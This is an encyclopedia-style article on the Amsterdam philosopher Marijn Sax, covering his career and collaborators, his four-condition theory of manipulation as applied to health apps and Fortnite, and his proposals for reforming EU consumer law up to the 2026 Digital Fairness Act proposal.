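# Marijn Sax, philosopher at the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam

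## Training, posts and collaborators

Marijn Sax is a philosopher and assistant professor at the Institute for Information Law (IViR), part of the law faculty of the University of Amsterdam. He studies how apps, games and online platforms influence what people do, when that influence amounts to manipulation, and how European law should respond. His 2021 doctoral thesis was about commercial health apps. Since then he has also written about video games, the software that selects news for individual readers, and the reform of European consumer law.

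The Institute for Information Law (IViR) began work in 1986, and the university's board formally established it in 1989. It is the oldest research institute in the law faculty and one of the largest centres in its field in the world. *About us* describes information law as the law on the production, marketing, distribution and use of information, which in practice covers copyright, media and telecommunications law, freedom of expression and privacy. Public money pays for the institute's core programme. The Dutch research council NWO and the European Union fund particular projects, and governments and occasionally private bodies commission studies. The institute also works with economists, computer scientists, communication scientists and philosophers, so Sax's background is less unusual there than it might seem.

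### What a digital choice environment is

Sax studies digital choice environments, which are apps, websites, games and platforms whose design shapes their users' choices. He also calls them "digital environments" or "digital choice architectures". The second term draws on the idea of choice architecture, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in 2008. In their sense, a canteen manager who puts the fruit at eye level and the cake at the back is a choice architect. Every option is still available, but more people take fruit because the manager has arranged the counter around how people tend to choose.

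Sax (2021), in *Between Empowerment and Manipulation*, explains how digital environments differ from physical ones. Designers of physical spaces had to study people first, then build something and leave it in place. The operator of an app can record what users do inside it, see which kinds of user respond to which design, and change the design, sometimes while people are still using it. Sax concludes that operators can in principle run these environments as "continuous experiments in behavior adjustment or optimization". Users see very little of this, and even a trained observer often cannot tell what data an operator holds on them or what it is used for.

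Sax wants a standard for telling legitimate from illegitimate influence. He does not object to influence as such, and grants that designers often use it responsibly.

In a December 2023 interview with the University of Amsterdam, Sax gave everyday examples such as choosing a product on the Dutch web shop bol.com, a film on Netflix, or an article in the app of the public broadcaster NOS. His most detailed example was the puzzle game Candy Crush, which shows players how they are doing against others. It makes players who fail actively choose between giving up and playing on, and offers a discount to those who want to quit. Each of these techniques has little effect alone, but players encounter them one after another, and together they lead players to spend more time and money than they have good reason to. Sax admitted that the techniques work on him too.

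The concept also includes time. Returning users have left a record of past behaviour and have often put something of value into the app, such as a few years of logged meals, so the operator can steer them more precisely than newcomers. Sax calls this an ongoing relationship. He concedes that "relationship" may feel a bit strong for dealings with an app, but keeps the word because an analysis of single clicks would miss what builds up from one to the next.

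### Degrees and doctorate

Sax has a bachelor's degree in political science, and a bachelor's and a master's in philosophy, both cum laude (with distinction). His PhD, also cum laude, is in law. It is the only law degree he lists in his staff profile, the Institute for Information Law's *Dr. Marijn Sax*, and in the 2023 interview he described himself as "originally a philosopher".

The earliest article on Sax's older Institute for Information Law profile is *Big data: Finders keepers, losers weepers?*, published in 2016. In it, he argued that companies that draw new insights out of existing data take it for granted that whoever finds an insight may keep the proceeds. He traced this to a libertarian view of property and found the assumptions behind it unconvincing. His argument concerned ethical justification and did not yet involve the European directives he discusses extensively in his later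 work.

Sax wrote a doctoral thesis at IViR and the university's philosophy department, and defended it online on 26 March 2021. In the thesis, Sax examines when for-profit health apps such as Fitbit and MyFitnessPal help their users and when they manipulate them, and uses the answer to reinterpret the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's 2005 law against misleading and aggressive treatment of consumers. The legal publisher Kluwer released a trade edition the same year in a series on information law.

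Three people from different disciplines supervised Sax. Natali Helberger, a lawyer, holds a university chair in law and digital technology with special emphasis on artificial intelligence, according to India Education Diary's *Millions in funding allocated to research into 'the algorithmic society'*. Beate Roessler, a philosopher, writes on privacy and personal autonomy, a person's capacity to act on their own aims and reasons. She connects the two by arguing that people who can control access to their lives can also control how they present themselves and how they decide. Nadine Bol, a communication scientist at Tilburg University, had worked on health apps with Sax and Helberger before the thesis was finished. In 2018 the three published an article on apps that blend health advice with commercial content in ways users find hard to detect.

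Sax wrote in his acknowledgements that every researcher claims to love interdisciplinary work, but that it is hard in practice because methods, vocabularies and even writing styles have to fit into one whole. He credited his supervisors with never being territorial about their own subjects; at times each seemed more interested in the other two disciplines. He also thanked a group of communication researchers for patiently explaining their field to a philosopher. He acknowledged that an outsider might find it odd for a philosopher to take a doctorate at a law institute, but said that non-lawyers nearly outnumbered lawyers at IViR. He kept attending the philosophy department's reading groups throughout, and called philosophy "the academic discipline I love most".

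In his thesis, Sax takes what he calls an external perspective on the directive. He begins with the practices of real apps, works out ethical standards for judging them, and then proposes readings of the directive's main terms that would cover the practices he finds wrong. He does not try to describe the law as completely as a lawyer would, or to survey the case law. He thinks legal rules have no single correct reading, but some readings are more plausible than others, and a reading that threw a whole area of law into disorder would be a poor one. He wanted his own readings to be "at the very least minimally plausible to legal professionals". That is a low standard, and a reading could meet it and still be far from anything a court would adopt. This may be one reason why, in later work with consumer lawyers, he also asks the EU to change the directive's text.

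Besides the supervisors, the committee had six members, four of them from Amsterdam. The other two were Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech in New York and Hans-W. Micklitz of the European University Institute in Italy. Nissenbaum is known for the theory of privacy as "contextual integrity", the idea that a flow of information should be judged by the norms of its setting. Micklitz studies consumer law.

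Sax's account of manipulation builds mainly on one that Nissenbaum, Roessler and the philosopher Daniel Susser published in 2019, so a supervisor and an examiner had helped write the theory he was extending. Micklitz had already co-written work with Sax. *Sax, M*, the Institute for Information Law's list of Sax's publications, lists their first joint report on consumer law under 9 March 2021, seventeen days before the defence.

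Nissenbaum also hosted Sax as a visiting doctoral researcher at the Digital Life Initiative, her research group at Cornell Tech, from September to December 2018. Grants from his own university and two Dutch funds, the Prins Bernhard Cultuurfonds and Studiefonds Ketel1, paid for the stay.

### Posts and grants

Sax stayed at the Institute for Information Law (IViR) as a postdoc and turned from health to news. He worked on the institute's *Rethinking news algorithms* project, whose team wanted to find out whether a news recommender, which selects and ranks articles for each reader, could nudge people towards a wider range of topics and perspectives without removing any options. The team planned to develop a normative framework for assessing diversity, a language model to measure it automatically, a model of how readers choose from the articles offered, and a working recommender to test in a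 field experiment with media companies.

As the philosopher, Sax worked on the normative questions of which kinds of diversity matter in a news feed and why, and whether nudging readers towards them is legitimate at all. The second question returns to the subject of his thesis, except that the person doing the steering now has a public purpose instead of a commercial one.

Sax joined a team from Amsterdam's two universities at a 24-hour hackathon held by the Dutch public broadcaster NPO, according to CCS.amsterdam, a research group in computational communication science. NPO wanted ways to bring more varied programmes to users of its streaming service. The team built a new page for exploring the catalogue and a feature that let users see what other people were watching.

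In August 2023 NWO awarded Sax a Veni, a personal grant of up to 280,000 euros that lets researchers who recently finished a PhD develop their own ideas for three years. His was one of 188 in that round, and one of three at the Amsterdam law school, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Veni grants for 25 UvA and Amsterdam UMC researchers* (2023). His project, the Institute for Information Law's *Nothing Personal?*, runs from January 2024 to December 2026. It starts from the idea that philosophers built their theories of manipulation around one person manipulating another, and that these theories do not fit platforms that influence millions of people at once.

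He became an assistant professor around the start of the project, most likely between 2023 and April 2025. His staff profiles do not date the appointment, but the older one, which includes publications up to 2023, lists him as a postdoc, and the University of Amsterdam's staff page gave the new title by 1 April 2025. His undated author page at Internet Policy Review also lists him as an assistant professor, and it carries a call for papers with a deadline of 1 February 2027.

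Besides his academic work, he writes in Dutch for general readers. In 2017 he warned in the newspaper *De Volkskrant* about health apps mixing commerce with advice. In a 2023 essay for a book review publication, he challenged effective altruism, the movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. He wrote about AI for the newspaper *Trouw* in 2025.

### Co-authors

Sax has written much of his philosophy alone, including his thesis, a 2021 article on health apps as manipulative environments and a 2022 article on news diversity and democratic theory. He has written most of his legal work with others, and the proposals for new consumer law each have between three and eight authors.

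Helberger is his most constant collaborator. After the 2018 article on health apps, she and Sax wrote together on consumer protection in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Micklitz co-wrote the 2022 article and the 2021 and 2024 reports, both of which the European consumers' organisation BEUC commissioned. In the 2022 article, *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) set out digital vulnerability, the idea that every consumer online is open to exploitation because the trader controls both the data and the design.

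Joanna Strycharz, a communication scientist, worked on the 2021 report and the 2022 article. In April 2021 she also wrote a newspaper piece with Sax and Helberger on the lack of policy for CoronaCheck, the Dutch Covid certificate app. Laurens Naudts and Michael Veale, who both work on the law of digital technology, joined for the second BEUC report, *Digital fairness for consumers* (Helberger, Kas, Micklitz and colleagues, 2024), and for a journal article by the same group that year.

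Sax's other collaborations have each produced one article. In 2021, he and Jef Ausloos examined the video game Fortnite, using his ethical theory of manipulation alongside European data protection and consumer law. He and Hao Wang wrote a 2025 article about people who game algorithmic systems, and he published a newspaper piece on AI the same month.

John Albert, the most recent of these co-authors, is an associate researcher at IViR, where he contributes to an observatory on the Digital Services Act, the EU law on the duties of online platforms. In May 2026 Albert, Sax and Helberger published *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief on the consumer law of that name, which the EU is still preparing. They called for a ban on design that subjects users to a provider's commercial interests and reduces their autonomy.

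## How apps and games manipulate their users

Sax's argument starts with how free apps make money. Most popular health apps cost nothing to install. Under what the industry calls a freemium model, their owners give away a basic version and hope that users will later pay for a subscription, buy something or look at advertisements. In *Optimization of What?*, Sax (2021) examined the business models that Apple and Google recommend to developers, along with the sale of user data. He found that under all of them, an app's owner can earn more when people use the app more and stay longer. Companies therefore tune their apps for engagement (the time and attention users give) and what the industry calls conversion (turning a user into a source of income).

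Developers use experiments to manipulate users. Google offers them a tool that tracks 500 events inside an app and lets them change the app's look for a chosen audience. Developers also run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a feature to different users and keep whichever does better, usually without trying to find out why.

An app's owner can use what it learns about returning users to help them or to manipulate them. If an app records when a user tends to crave snacks, it can remind her of her diet at those times. The owner could use the same record to decide when to advertise a snack bar. Since helping users and manipulating them take much the same data and tools, Sax concludes that judging an app requires looking at what the company uses the technology for as well as at the technology itself.

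### The fitness bracelet

Shortly after he started his PhD, Sax got a Garmin fitness bracelet, which recorded his heart rate, steps, stairs climbed and calories burned. The Garmin Connect app inferred his habits from these data and sent him messages called Insights. In one, it predicted that he would take only 5,600 steps that day and suggested a walk. In another, it reported that 67 per cent of people of his age and sex had slept more than he had in the past month. The app also kept adjusting his step goal without disclosing how.

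Some Insights included links to wellness tips from the Cleveland Clinic, presented in the same style as Garmin's own advice. The linked pages carried a banner for a web shop. Nothing marked the links as advertising, and Sax could only presume that someone had paid for them. The advertising industry calls this native advertising because it takes the form of the surrounding content.

Sax describes Garmin Connect as "proto-hypernudging". The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word hypernudge for a nudge that a system keeps updating and personalising from live data. Garmin Connect did this only in part. Its advice differed from user to user, but the tone and layout did not seem to, and the advertising matched only the general topic of a message. Sax predicted that Garmin would get better at persuading users to do what was profitable for the company. He suggested that it could test different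 tones on each user, or work out when each was most susceptible to an advertisement, but he had no evidence that it was doing either.

### Four conditions

People say that they manipulate juggling balls, elections and lovers. Sax does not try to cover all of this. He wants a technical definition that picks out one particular wrong, and he places it between rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and coercion, which leaves someone no reasonable alternative. A manipulator instead infiltrates another person's decision-making. In the thesis, Sax speaks of manipulation only when four conditions hold together:

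1. The manipulator acts intentionally.
2. The manipulator makes use of the other person for the manipulator's own ends, and either disregards that person's true interests or "encapsulates" them, which means attending to them only because it pays.
3. The manipulator targets characteristics of the person that the manipulator knows, presumes or infers to be exploitable.
4. The manipulator never announces or emphasises the attempt, although it may still work on someone who discovers it.

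Meeting only two or three of these conditions does not make an app or game slightly manipulative. Sax doesn't specify which techniques a manipulator must use, because he thinks manipulators start with a goal and use whatever means will achieve it.

The definition of manipulation does not require a wish to harm. It excludes a mother who says she "manipulated" her daughter into staying home to do homework, because she acts out of concern for the girl, and Sax counts this as a strength. But it also excludes a well-meaning operator who secretly steers users through their biases for their own good. Sax has to object to that operator on other grounds, such as his view that an app respects autonomy only if users know enough about the steering to endorse it.

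Garmin Connect is a doubtful case under these conditions. Garmin designed it on purpose, had commercial ends and did not label the links. But the advertising matched the topic of a message and did not single out a weakness of the reader. Sax says that the wish to be healthy can itself be an exploitable characteristic, but if it is, almost any health advertisement meets the targeting condition.

Sax anticipates this problem in a footnote to the article, where he grants that on a stretched reading even a billboard meets all four conditions. He replies that not every case of manipulation deserves the same scrutiny. A billboard shows everyone the same message in one place, while the owner of an app can get to know each user over time and reach them at any moment. This reply is sensible, but it means the definition alone does not separate health apps from ordinary advertising. They differ in how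 closely a company can target one person, which is a matter of degree.

### Is engagement good for health?

Of the four conditions, Sax has to argue hardest for the disregard of users' interests, because health apps offer something everyone wants. His main example is MyFitnessPal, a calorie counter with more than 150 million users, according to the thesis. The sportswear company Under Armour bought it in 2015 for $475 million. When Sax examined the app, two lines at the top of the home screen dealt with calories. Most of the rest was blog posts on recipes, yoga, sleep and many other topics, and many of them contained native advertising. Posts presented headphones, alarm clocks and skincare products as part of a healthy life.

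Sax argues that the connection between spending time on a health app and benefiting from it is accidental. He cites studies suggesting that MyFitnessPal can trigger problematic eating habits in people with a history of eating disorders, though it helps some of them. He also cites interviews with Australian women who reported frustration and guilt over food-tracking apps. A company that put health first would sometimes want a user to open the app less. Pushing everyone to use it as much as possible disregards their true interests, even though some of them become healthier.

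He also considers the reply that competition will force companies to serve their users. He says competition only forces them to convince users that they are doing so, and that users often can't see enough to judge whether it's true.

Sax stresses that this argument depends on companies pursuing engagement indiscriminately, but outsiders have little evidence about whether they do. For the meditation app Headspace, he turned to job advertisements. In October 2018 the company was looking for a data analyst to find "key levers for new user growth, retention, and revenue". Sax writes that such texts suggest, but do not prove, that Headspace puts engagement first. Later in the article he drops this caution and describes the app as run like a never-ending experiment. The cautious version is better, because the lines he quotes show a company that wanted to grow and to test things, but don't mention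 looking for users' weaknesses.

### Vulnerability and trust

In the article, Sax replaced the thesis's term "vulnerabilities" with "exploitable characteristics" because lawyers tend to reserve "vulnerable" for fixed groups, such as children or the elderly, and he means something much wider. Some of these characteristics concern a user's health, such as a weak knee or a risk of sliding back into depression. Others are biases in thought and feeling, such as a tendency to stick with default settings. An app's owner can use knowledge of both kinds to help the user. For example, a running app with a record of injuries can suggest a safer training schedule.

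Sax's most disturbing example is an internal Facebook document, obtained by Australian journalists in 2017, about algorithms that would let advertisers find "moments when young people need a confidence boost". He treats it as a warning of where the pursuit of engagement can lead, but does not claim that health apps do this. He adds that companies may create weaknesses as well as find them, for instance by telling users that nearly everything they do affects their health and that they should manage it all through an app.

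Trust also makes users vulnerable. They have to trust an app's owner to keep their data safe and to use what it reveals properly. But because trust is a state of mind, a designer can produce it without deserving it. Sax gives the example of a mental health chatbot. People may tell it things they would be ashamed to tell a person, and if its owner uses those confidences for marketing, the owner betrays their trust.

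Sax uses the word "trust" for how people feel about apps such as calorie counters, though he concedes that some users expect little from their apps and often writes "trust(-like)". He keeps the word partly because developers use it themselves. On Apple's advice pages, they describe building trust with users before asking for money. A betrayal of trust is worse when more is at stake. Exploiting a friend's deepest fears is worse than eating a sandwich they asked you to hold, and Sax thinks betraying someone's trust about their health is closer to exploiting their fears.

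### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Sax took much of this from a 2019 account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. They too treat manipulation as a wrong, and as a way of infiltrating someone's decisions by exploiting vulnerabilities, but they define it as hidden. They argue that once I know you are trying to get me to do something, I weigh your attempt along with other things when I decide, and I remain an author of my decision. They think manipulation is wrong because it takes this authorship away.

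Sax replies with the example of an imaginary former data scientist at Headspace who knows exactly how the company targets its users. When she opens the app, it plays on one of her insecurities at the right moment, and she buys a subscription even though she can explain every step. Susser and his colleagues could accept this story and say that the influence on her is no longer manipulation, so the dispute is partly about what the word means. But Sax also objects to a company building a system that keeps searching for every user's weak spots in order to profit from them, whether or not users know about it.

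His fourth condition, concealment, fits badly with this. His definition requires only that manipulators never announce or emphasise what they do, but when he explains why ordinary selling is not manipulation, he also requires them to try to obscure their aim and means. On either version, a company that announced on every screen that it was targeting users' insecurities would not be manipulating them, even though it would be running the kind of system he objects to. He might have done better to treat concealment as typical of manipulation rather than as a condition of it.

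### Single acts and whole environments

Philosophers call manipulation a success concept, meaning that a failed attempt does not count as manipulation. This makes manipulation very hard to establish for an app with tens of millions of users, because someone would have to check an enormous number of separate interactions. Sax follows Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum in looking instead at manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. He calls a digital environment manipulative if its design and operation make it almost certain that at least some users will be manipulated. It is enough that the owner designed the environment on purpose and was reasonably sure of the result, even without intending to manipulate any particular user.

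Sax also draws on republican political theory to argue for looking beyond single acts. The theory holds that someone who can interfere with you has power over you even if they never interfere. An app's owner gains this power just by collecting data about its users.

Sax's argument is conceptual, so he does not measure how many users are affected or how much time or money they lose. He also says that he is not criticising all health apps. The "at least some users" condition is easy to meet for an app with fifty million users, since a trick that works on one person in a million would satisfy it. Whether such an app counts as manipulative therefore depends mostly on the conditions about intention and targeting, which are the hardest for outsiders to check.

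### What manipulation does to autonomy

Sax, like Susser and his colleagues, thinks manipulation harms people's autonomy more deeply than their finances. In a 2018 article, Sax, Helberger and Bol argued that autonomy requires independence, authenticity and options. Their example is a woman named Jenn who goes for a hike because she likes nature and exercise. She is independent if she herself decides which of her desires to act on. If someone planted those desires by secretly targeting her weaknesses, they are not authentically hers, even if she then decides carefully whether to act on them. If there are no forests left where she lives, she lacks the options to live as she wants.

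The three applied these requirements separately to installing an app, starting to use it and continuing to use it. This is useful because the answers can differ between stages. Someone may freely pick a recipe app from a long list and months later want products that its owner has taught her to want. One of their cases was a Dutch recipe app with comments by dieticians. Below a recipe, a text in the same type and layout introduced a man called John, whose mission was to get everyone eating fish every week. Its link led to a web shop that sold fish.

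They also surveyed 1,029 Dutch mobile users, including people who did not use health apps. They asked about attitudes to the apps and their practices because they saw no good way to measure autonomy directly. Such a survey can show whether people suspect a commercial motive, but not whether the apps have undermined their autonomy.

In the thesis, Sax adds that autonomy depends on relationships. People learn to see themselves as able to make their own decisions partly because others treat them that way. An environment that treats them as a source of revenue may therefore weaken this confidence, even if no single decision goes wrong. Sax raises this as a concern but gives no evidence that apps have this effect.

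### Fortnite

In *Getting under your skin(s)* (2021), Sax and Ausloos extended the analysis to video games. Epic Games' Fortnite had 250 million registered players, many of them children. It is free to play, but brought in an estimated 2.4 billion dollars in 2018, largely from virtual items and from passes that give players faster progress and better rewards. Critics had called the game addictive, but Sax and Ausloos find that word alarmist and prefer "engagement-by-design".

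They were more worried about what Epic was adding to the game. The musician Marshmello had given a concert inside it, which players attended as their characters, and Epic had temporarily remodelled parts of the game after *Star Wars*, *Avengers* and *John Wick*. In their view, Fortnite was becoming a content delivery platform, through which other companies reach players with things unrelated to the game. To do well, players have to be absorbed in the action on screen, but under European consumer law they are expected, as buyers, to be critical and alert. They can hardly be both at once, especially as the game does not look like a marketplace.

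Sax had argued that health apps call for special vigilance because everyone needs health. Since nobody needs Fortnite in the same way, the case against it has to rest mainly on how absorbed its players are and how young many of them are. Unlike the thesis, Sax and Ausloos judged the "manipulative potential" of the finished game regardless of what Epic had intended, because they could not see inside the company.

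Sax was less guarded in a December 2023 interview with the University of Amsterdam, calling it "repulsive" that children were being manipulated into spending money they often did not have. He also recalled a developer who had worked on Fortnite giving a cynical conference talk on how to keep people playing for as long as possible. If his recollection is fair, the talk is some evidence of an aim to keep players in the game, but it does not show whether anyone set out to exploit their weaknesses.

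### From persons to platforms

Sax's current project starts from the complaint that theories about "person A manipulating person B" do not fit platforms such as TikTok or Facebook. The complaint also applies to his own thesis, which bases its definition of manipulation on cases of one person using another as a pawn and only then moves to whole environments. In the 2023 interview, he suggested that the definition might also include the stronger position that lets a seller put pressure on a buyer. This would shift attention from the manipulator's intentions to the relative positions of the two sides.

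Sax's encyclopedia entry, *Manipulation* (2025), is more tentative than his thesis. He says that philosophers have not agreed on a definition, but he names some common threads. Manipulators make others serve their ends, typically target known or presumed weaknesses or circumstances, and try to hide their practices. This summary leaves out disregard for the other person's true interests. He later treats intention as a difficulty, because if a court demanded proof that a company had intentionally and successfully manipulated a particular person, hardly anyone could supply it. As in the thesis, he instead examines deliberate design choices that can reasonably be expected to manipulate some users. These changes need not mean that he has given up his four conditions, since an encyclopedia entry has to report on a whole field.

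Other philosophers doubt that the definition of manipulation should include intention. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), leave open whether online manipulation must involve intentions, whether it can happen in plain sight and whether it is always wrong. In a chapter of their collection, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt discuss the kind of manipulation Sax writes about, which results from maximising engagement. They think it emerges from a system as a whole and that nobody can trace it to any one agent's intentions.

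Sax partly answers this in a footnote to the thesis. He accepts that a company may target a particular weakness without intending to, but argues that it designed the system deliberately and could foresee that the system would find some weaknesses to target. That seems right for a single company that runs its own experiments. It is less convincing when the effect arises from interactions between a platform, its advertisers and millions of users, none of whom controls the whole.

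Anne Barnhill, in the same collection, questions whether it is worth arguing so much over what counts as manipulation. She would rather ask what worries people when they use the word, and whether that worry is justified. Sax's method is similar, since he chose his definition to capture one particular worry. But he also has regulators in mind, because the EU has already put the word "manipulation" into its laws without defining it, and he fears that this leaves lobbyists free to decide what it means.

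## From ethical theory to European consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) applies to any trader who sells to consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based. Sax chose it as the legal counterpart to his theory of manipulation because it also deals with how to distinguish ordinary commercial influence from influence that undermines people's ability to decide for themselves. Data protection law suited him less well because it governs how companies process personal data but does not expressly cover how they then use the results on people. Other scholars had also already examined health apps under it.

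### How the directive works

The directive has three layers, and courts usually start with the most specific, an annex listing practices that are always unfair. Traders may not, for instance, falsely claim that a product cures an illness, or pay for promotion in editorial content without making that clear. Nobody has to show that a practice on this blacklist affects consumers.

The middle layer covers misleading and aggressive practices. Traders mislead when they give false or deceptive information, or hide something consumers need to know, including the fact that a message is advertising. They act aggressively when they use harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over consumers to pressure them in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Either kind of practice must also be likely to lead consumers to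 a "transactional decision", such as buying, paying or cancelling, that they would not otherwise have made.

A general clause covers the remaining practices. Under it, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care people can reasonably expect of a trader under honest market practice and good faith.

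This average consumer is a legal construct, a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. In the Compass Banca case of November 2024, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that biases can impair even this person's decisions. A separate rule covers groups who are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a trader could foresee that a practice would affect only such a group, judges assess the practice from the perspective of the group's average member.

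For most products, national parliaments cannot set stricter rules than the EU's. Anyone who wants more consumer protection has to persuade judges to interpret the EU rules differently or persuade the EU to change them, and Sax has tried both.

### Autonomy over time

Micklitz wrote in 2006 that consumer autonomy is central to the directive, but that the concept seemed "largely incomprehensible" on its own and needed a reference point outside the legal system. In his thesis, Sax offers his own theory of autonomy as that reference point. He presents it as an elaboration of an idea already in German law. In 1983 Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to informational self-determination, under which people in principle decide who may learn and use their personal data.

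Sax's disagreement with the usual reading is mainly about time. A court applying the directive looks for a decision, such as a purchase, and checks whether the trader distorted it. Sax thinks this focus on separate decisions is incomplete and outdated. Someone may use a health app for years, and its design affects which habits she forms and how competent she feels to look after her own health. He concludes only that companies may not build manipulative apps, not that they have a duty to promote autonomy as much as possible. He expects particular features to be judged manipulative more often than whole apps.

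Sax also sees the directive as a limit on what traders may do with their greater power and knowledge, so undue influence is a natural place for his theory. If collecting data about users already gives an app's owner power over them, as he argues, then the owner is in the position of power that the definition requires. The rest of the definition fits less well. In the Orange Polska case of 2019, the Court of Justice described undue influence as "forced conditioning of the consumer's will", and a well-timed message hardly feels like force. The definition also depends on whether people can make an informed decision. Sax counts his imaginary former Headspace employee as manipulated even though she is as well informed as a customer can be, and a judge could easily disagree with him.

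The rule on vulnerable groups is also narrower than Sax's theory. It lists infirmity, age and credulity, which are fairly lasting traits that identify a kind of person. The characteristics Sax considers exploitable include passing moods and habits that only a company with the right data could notice.

### An advertisement at ten to nine

Suppose a calorie-counting app's records show that a user tends to crave something sweet at about nine in the evening. At ten to nine, the app's owner shows her an advertisement for a snack bar. The advertisement is clearly labelled and gives the correct price and ingredients.

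The label keeps the advertisement off the blacklist. Without it, the owner might face the same problem as the recipe app that slipped in a link to a fish shop below its recipes. Nothing in the advertisement is false, either. The user doesn't know why it appeared when it did, but a court would call that a misleading omission only if it were persuaded that she needed the information to decide whether to buy a snack bar. To call the practice aggressive, the court would have to treat a single message as pressure.

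The user is left with the general clause. She has a good argument on professional diligence, because a company that invites people to trust it with their diets and then uses their records to sell them snacks is hardly acting in good faith. But she also has to show that the advertisement would distort the average consumer's behaviour, and a reasonably cautious person can ignore an advertisement for a snack bar. She is unlikely to qualify as a vulnerable consumer, since she is not ill, very young or credulous, and people with a craving at nine o'clock probably don't count as a group. The court would therefore compare her with a reasonably cautious person, even though the company chose that moment because she would be less cautious than usual.

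### Everyone is vulnerable

Digital vulnerability, the concept that Helberger, Sax, Strycharz and Micklitz proposed in 2022, is an answer to cases like this. They describe it as a "universal state of defencelessness" and give it three further features:

- It is architectural, because it comes from the way a trader builds an app or shop as well as from anything about the customer.
- It is relational, because it develops in dealings between two parties with very unequal power and knowledge.
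- It is data-driven, because data let the trader find out when and how a particular person is easiest to influence.

The directive treats the cautious average consumer as the rule and the vulnerable consumer as the exception. Helberger and her co-authors reverse this for digital markets. A court that followed them would pay less attention to the customer's characteristics and more to what the trader has built. It would consider the craving at nine o'clock because the app's owner had a system that could detect it and act on it.

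One difficulty is that if "vulnerable" applies to everyone, it no longer identifies the people in most danger, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who uses the same calorie counter. Legislators could still give such people extra protection, but they would need another criterion to identify them. Another difficulty is that shopkeepers have always known their regulars' weaknesses. If every digital trader has an advantage over every customer, the law has to forbid some uses of that advantage and allow others, and the idea of universal vulnerability doesn't show which. Sax's theory of manipulation might, which is a reason to keep the theory and the idea of universal vulnerability together.

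### Rewriting the directive

In 2021, in *EU Consumer Protection 2.0*, their report for the consumer organisation BEUC, Sax and his co-authors traced the problem to structural asymmetries in digital markets. "Digital asymmetry" is their name for the imbalance of power and information between traders and consumers. By 2024, in the second BEUC report and the article *Towards Digital Fairness*, the group was proposing specific changes to the directive. Albert and colleagues took these up in their brief of May 2026, which makes six demands:

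1. Ban hostile and unfair design that structurally subjects users to a provider's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy.
2. Widen "commercial practices" to include "digital commercial practices", so that the law covers every influence, design and interaction that consumers meet online.
3. Replace "professional diligence" with "digital professional diligence", and make clear that exploiting digital asymmetry or digital vulnerability breaches it.
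4. Add manipulative, deceptive and addictive design to the blacklist, for users of all ages.
5. Reverse the burden of proof, so that traders have to show that their designs do not exploit asymmetry or vulnerability.
6. Clarify how the directive relates to the Digital Services Act (DSA), and give consumers rights they can use under both.

The third demand would settle the first half of the snack-bar case, because exploiting a craving would by definition breach diligence. The user would still have to meet the average-consumer test, unless legislators also changed the second half of the clause.

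Albert and colleagues explain why the DSA isn't enough. It obliges very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, including risks to public health. In three rounds of these assessments, platforms largely avoided discussing the effects of their own design and wrote instead about "bad actors" who post illegal or harmful content. The DSA's rule against manipulative interfaces excludes practices that the UCPD or data protection law already covers. Neither the duty to assess risks nor the rule on interfaces gives consumers a concrete right against a platform. The rule on interfaces also applies only to online platforms, which publish what their users post, so it would not cover many health apps.

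The case for reversing the burden of proof is that the evidence is on the trader's servers. Sax faced this problem himself when he had to judge Headspace from its job advertisements. *Towards Digital Fairness* (2024) proposes a moderate version, in which a trader has to explain itself and disclose evidence once there is "an indication of an unfair commercial practice". The fifth demand, as worded in the brief, doesn't require any such indication, so a small web shop might have to prove that nothing in its design exploits anyone, which is close to impossible. The moderate version is easier to defend and closer to existing law, since courts can already require traders to back up factual claims in their advertising.

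### A word without a definition

Sax complains that EU legislation, including the DSA and the AI Act, forbids manipulation without defining it. He is right about both laws. Article 25 of the DSA forbids platforms from running interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The word "otherwise" implies that manipulation is one way of distorting a decision, but the article doesn't distinguish it from the others. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions. Neither law includes manipulation in its list of definitions.

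Those conditions partly substitute for a definition, though. The AI Act's ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A court could decide many cases on these points without a theory of manipulation. The European Commission also published guidelines in February 2025 that explain the term, although they do not bind the courts. The harm threshold may limit the ban's practical use for Sax's purposes, because few people suffer significant harm from a snack bar or an unwanted subscription, even if a company sells it by the methods he objects to.

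### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act. The act would repeal the UCPD and move most of its content into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. When the proposal appeared, the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not yet taken positions on it. If they pass it, traders would have twelve months to comply, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could then investigate some large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

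The proposal most resembles the brief in its blacklist. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises European Digital Rights, a network of civil rights groups, reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that it would ban ten deceptive designs outright, including fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The law firm Freshfields had argued that such lists date quickly and discourage companies from experimenting with design. The Commission has answered the first objection by giving itself the power to add new patterns later. The second objection is weaker, since some of those experiments are ones Sax thinks companies should stop.

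The rules on addictive design would be less strict. Features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks (counts of how many days in a row someone has used an app) would stay legal for adults, and companies would mainly have to let users turn them off. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. A separate proposal, the Kids Act, would ban them for children. Albert and colleagues had wanted the same protection for all ages.

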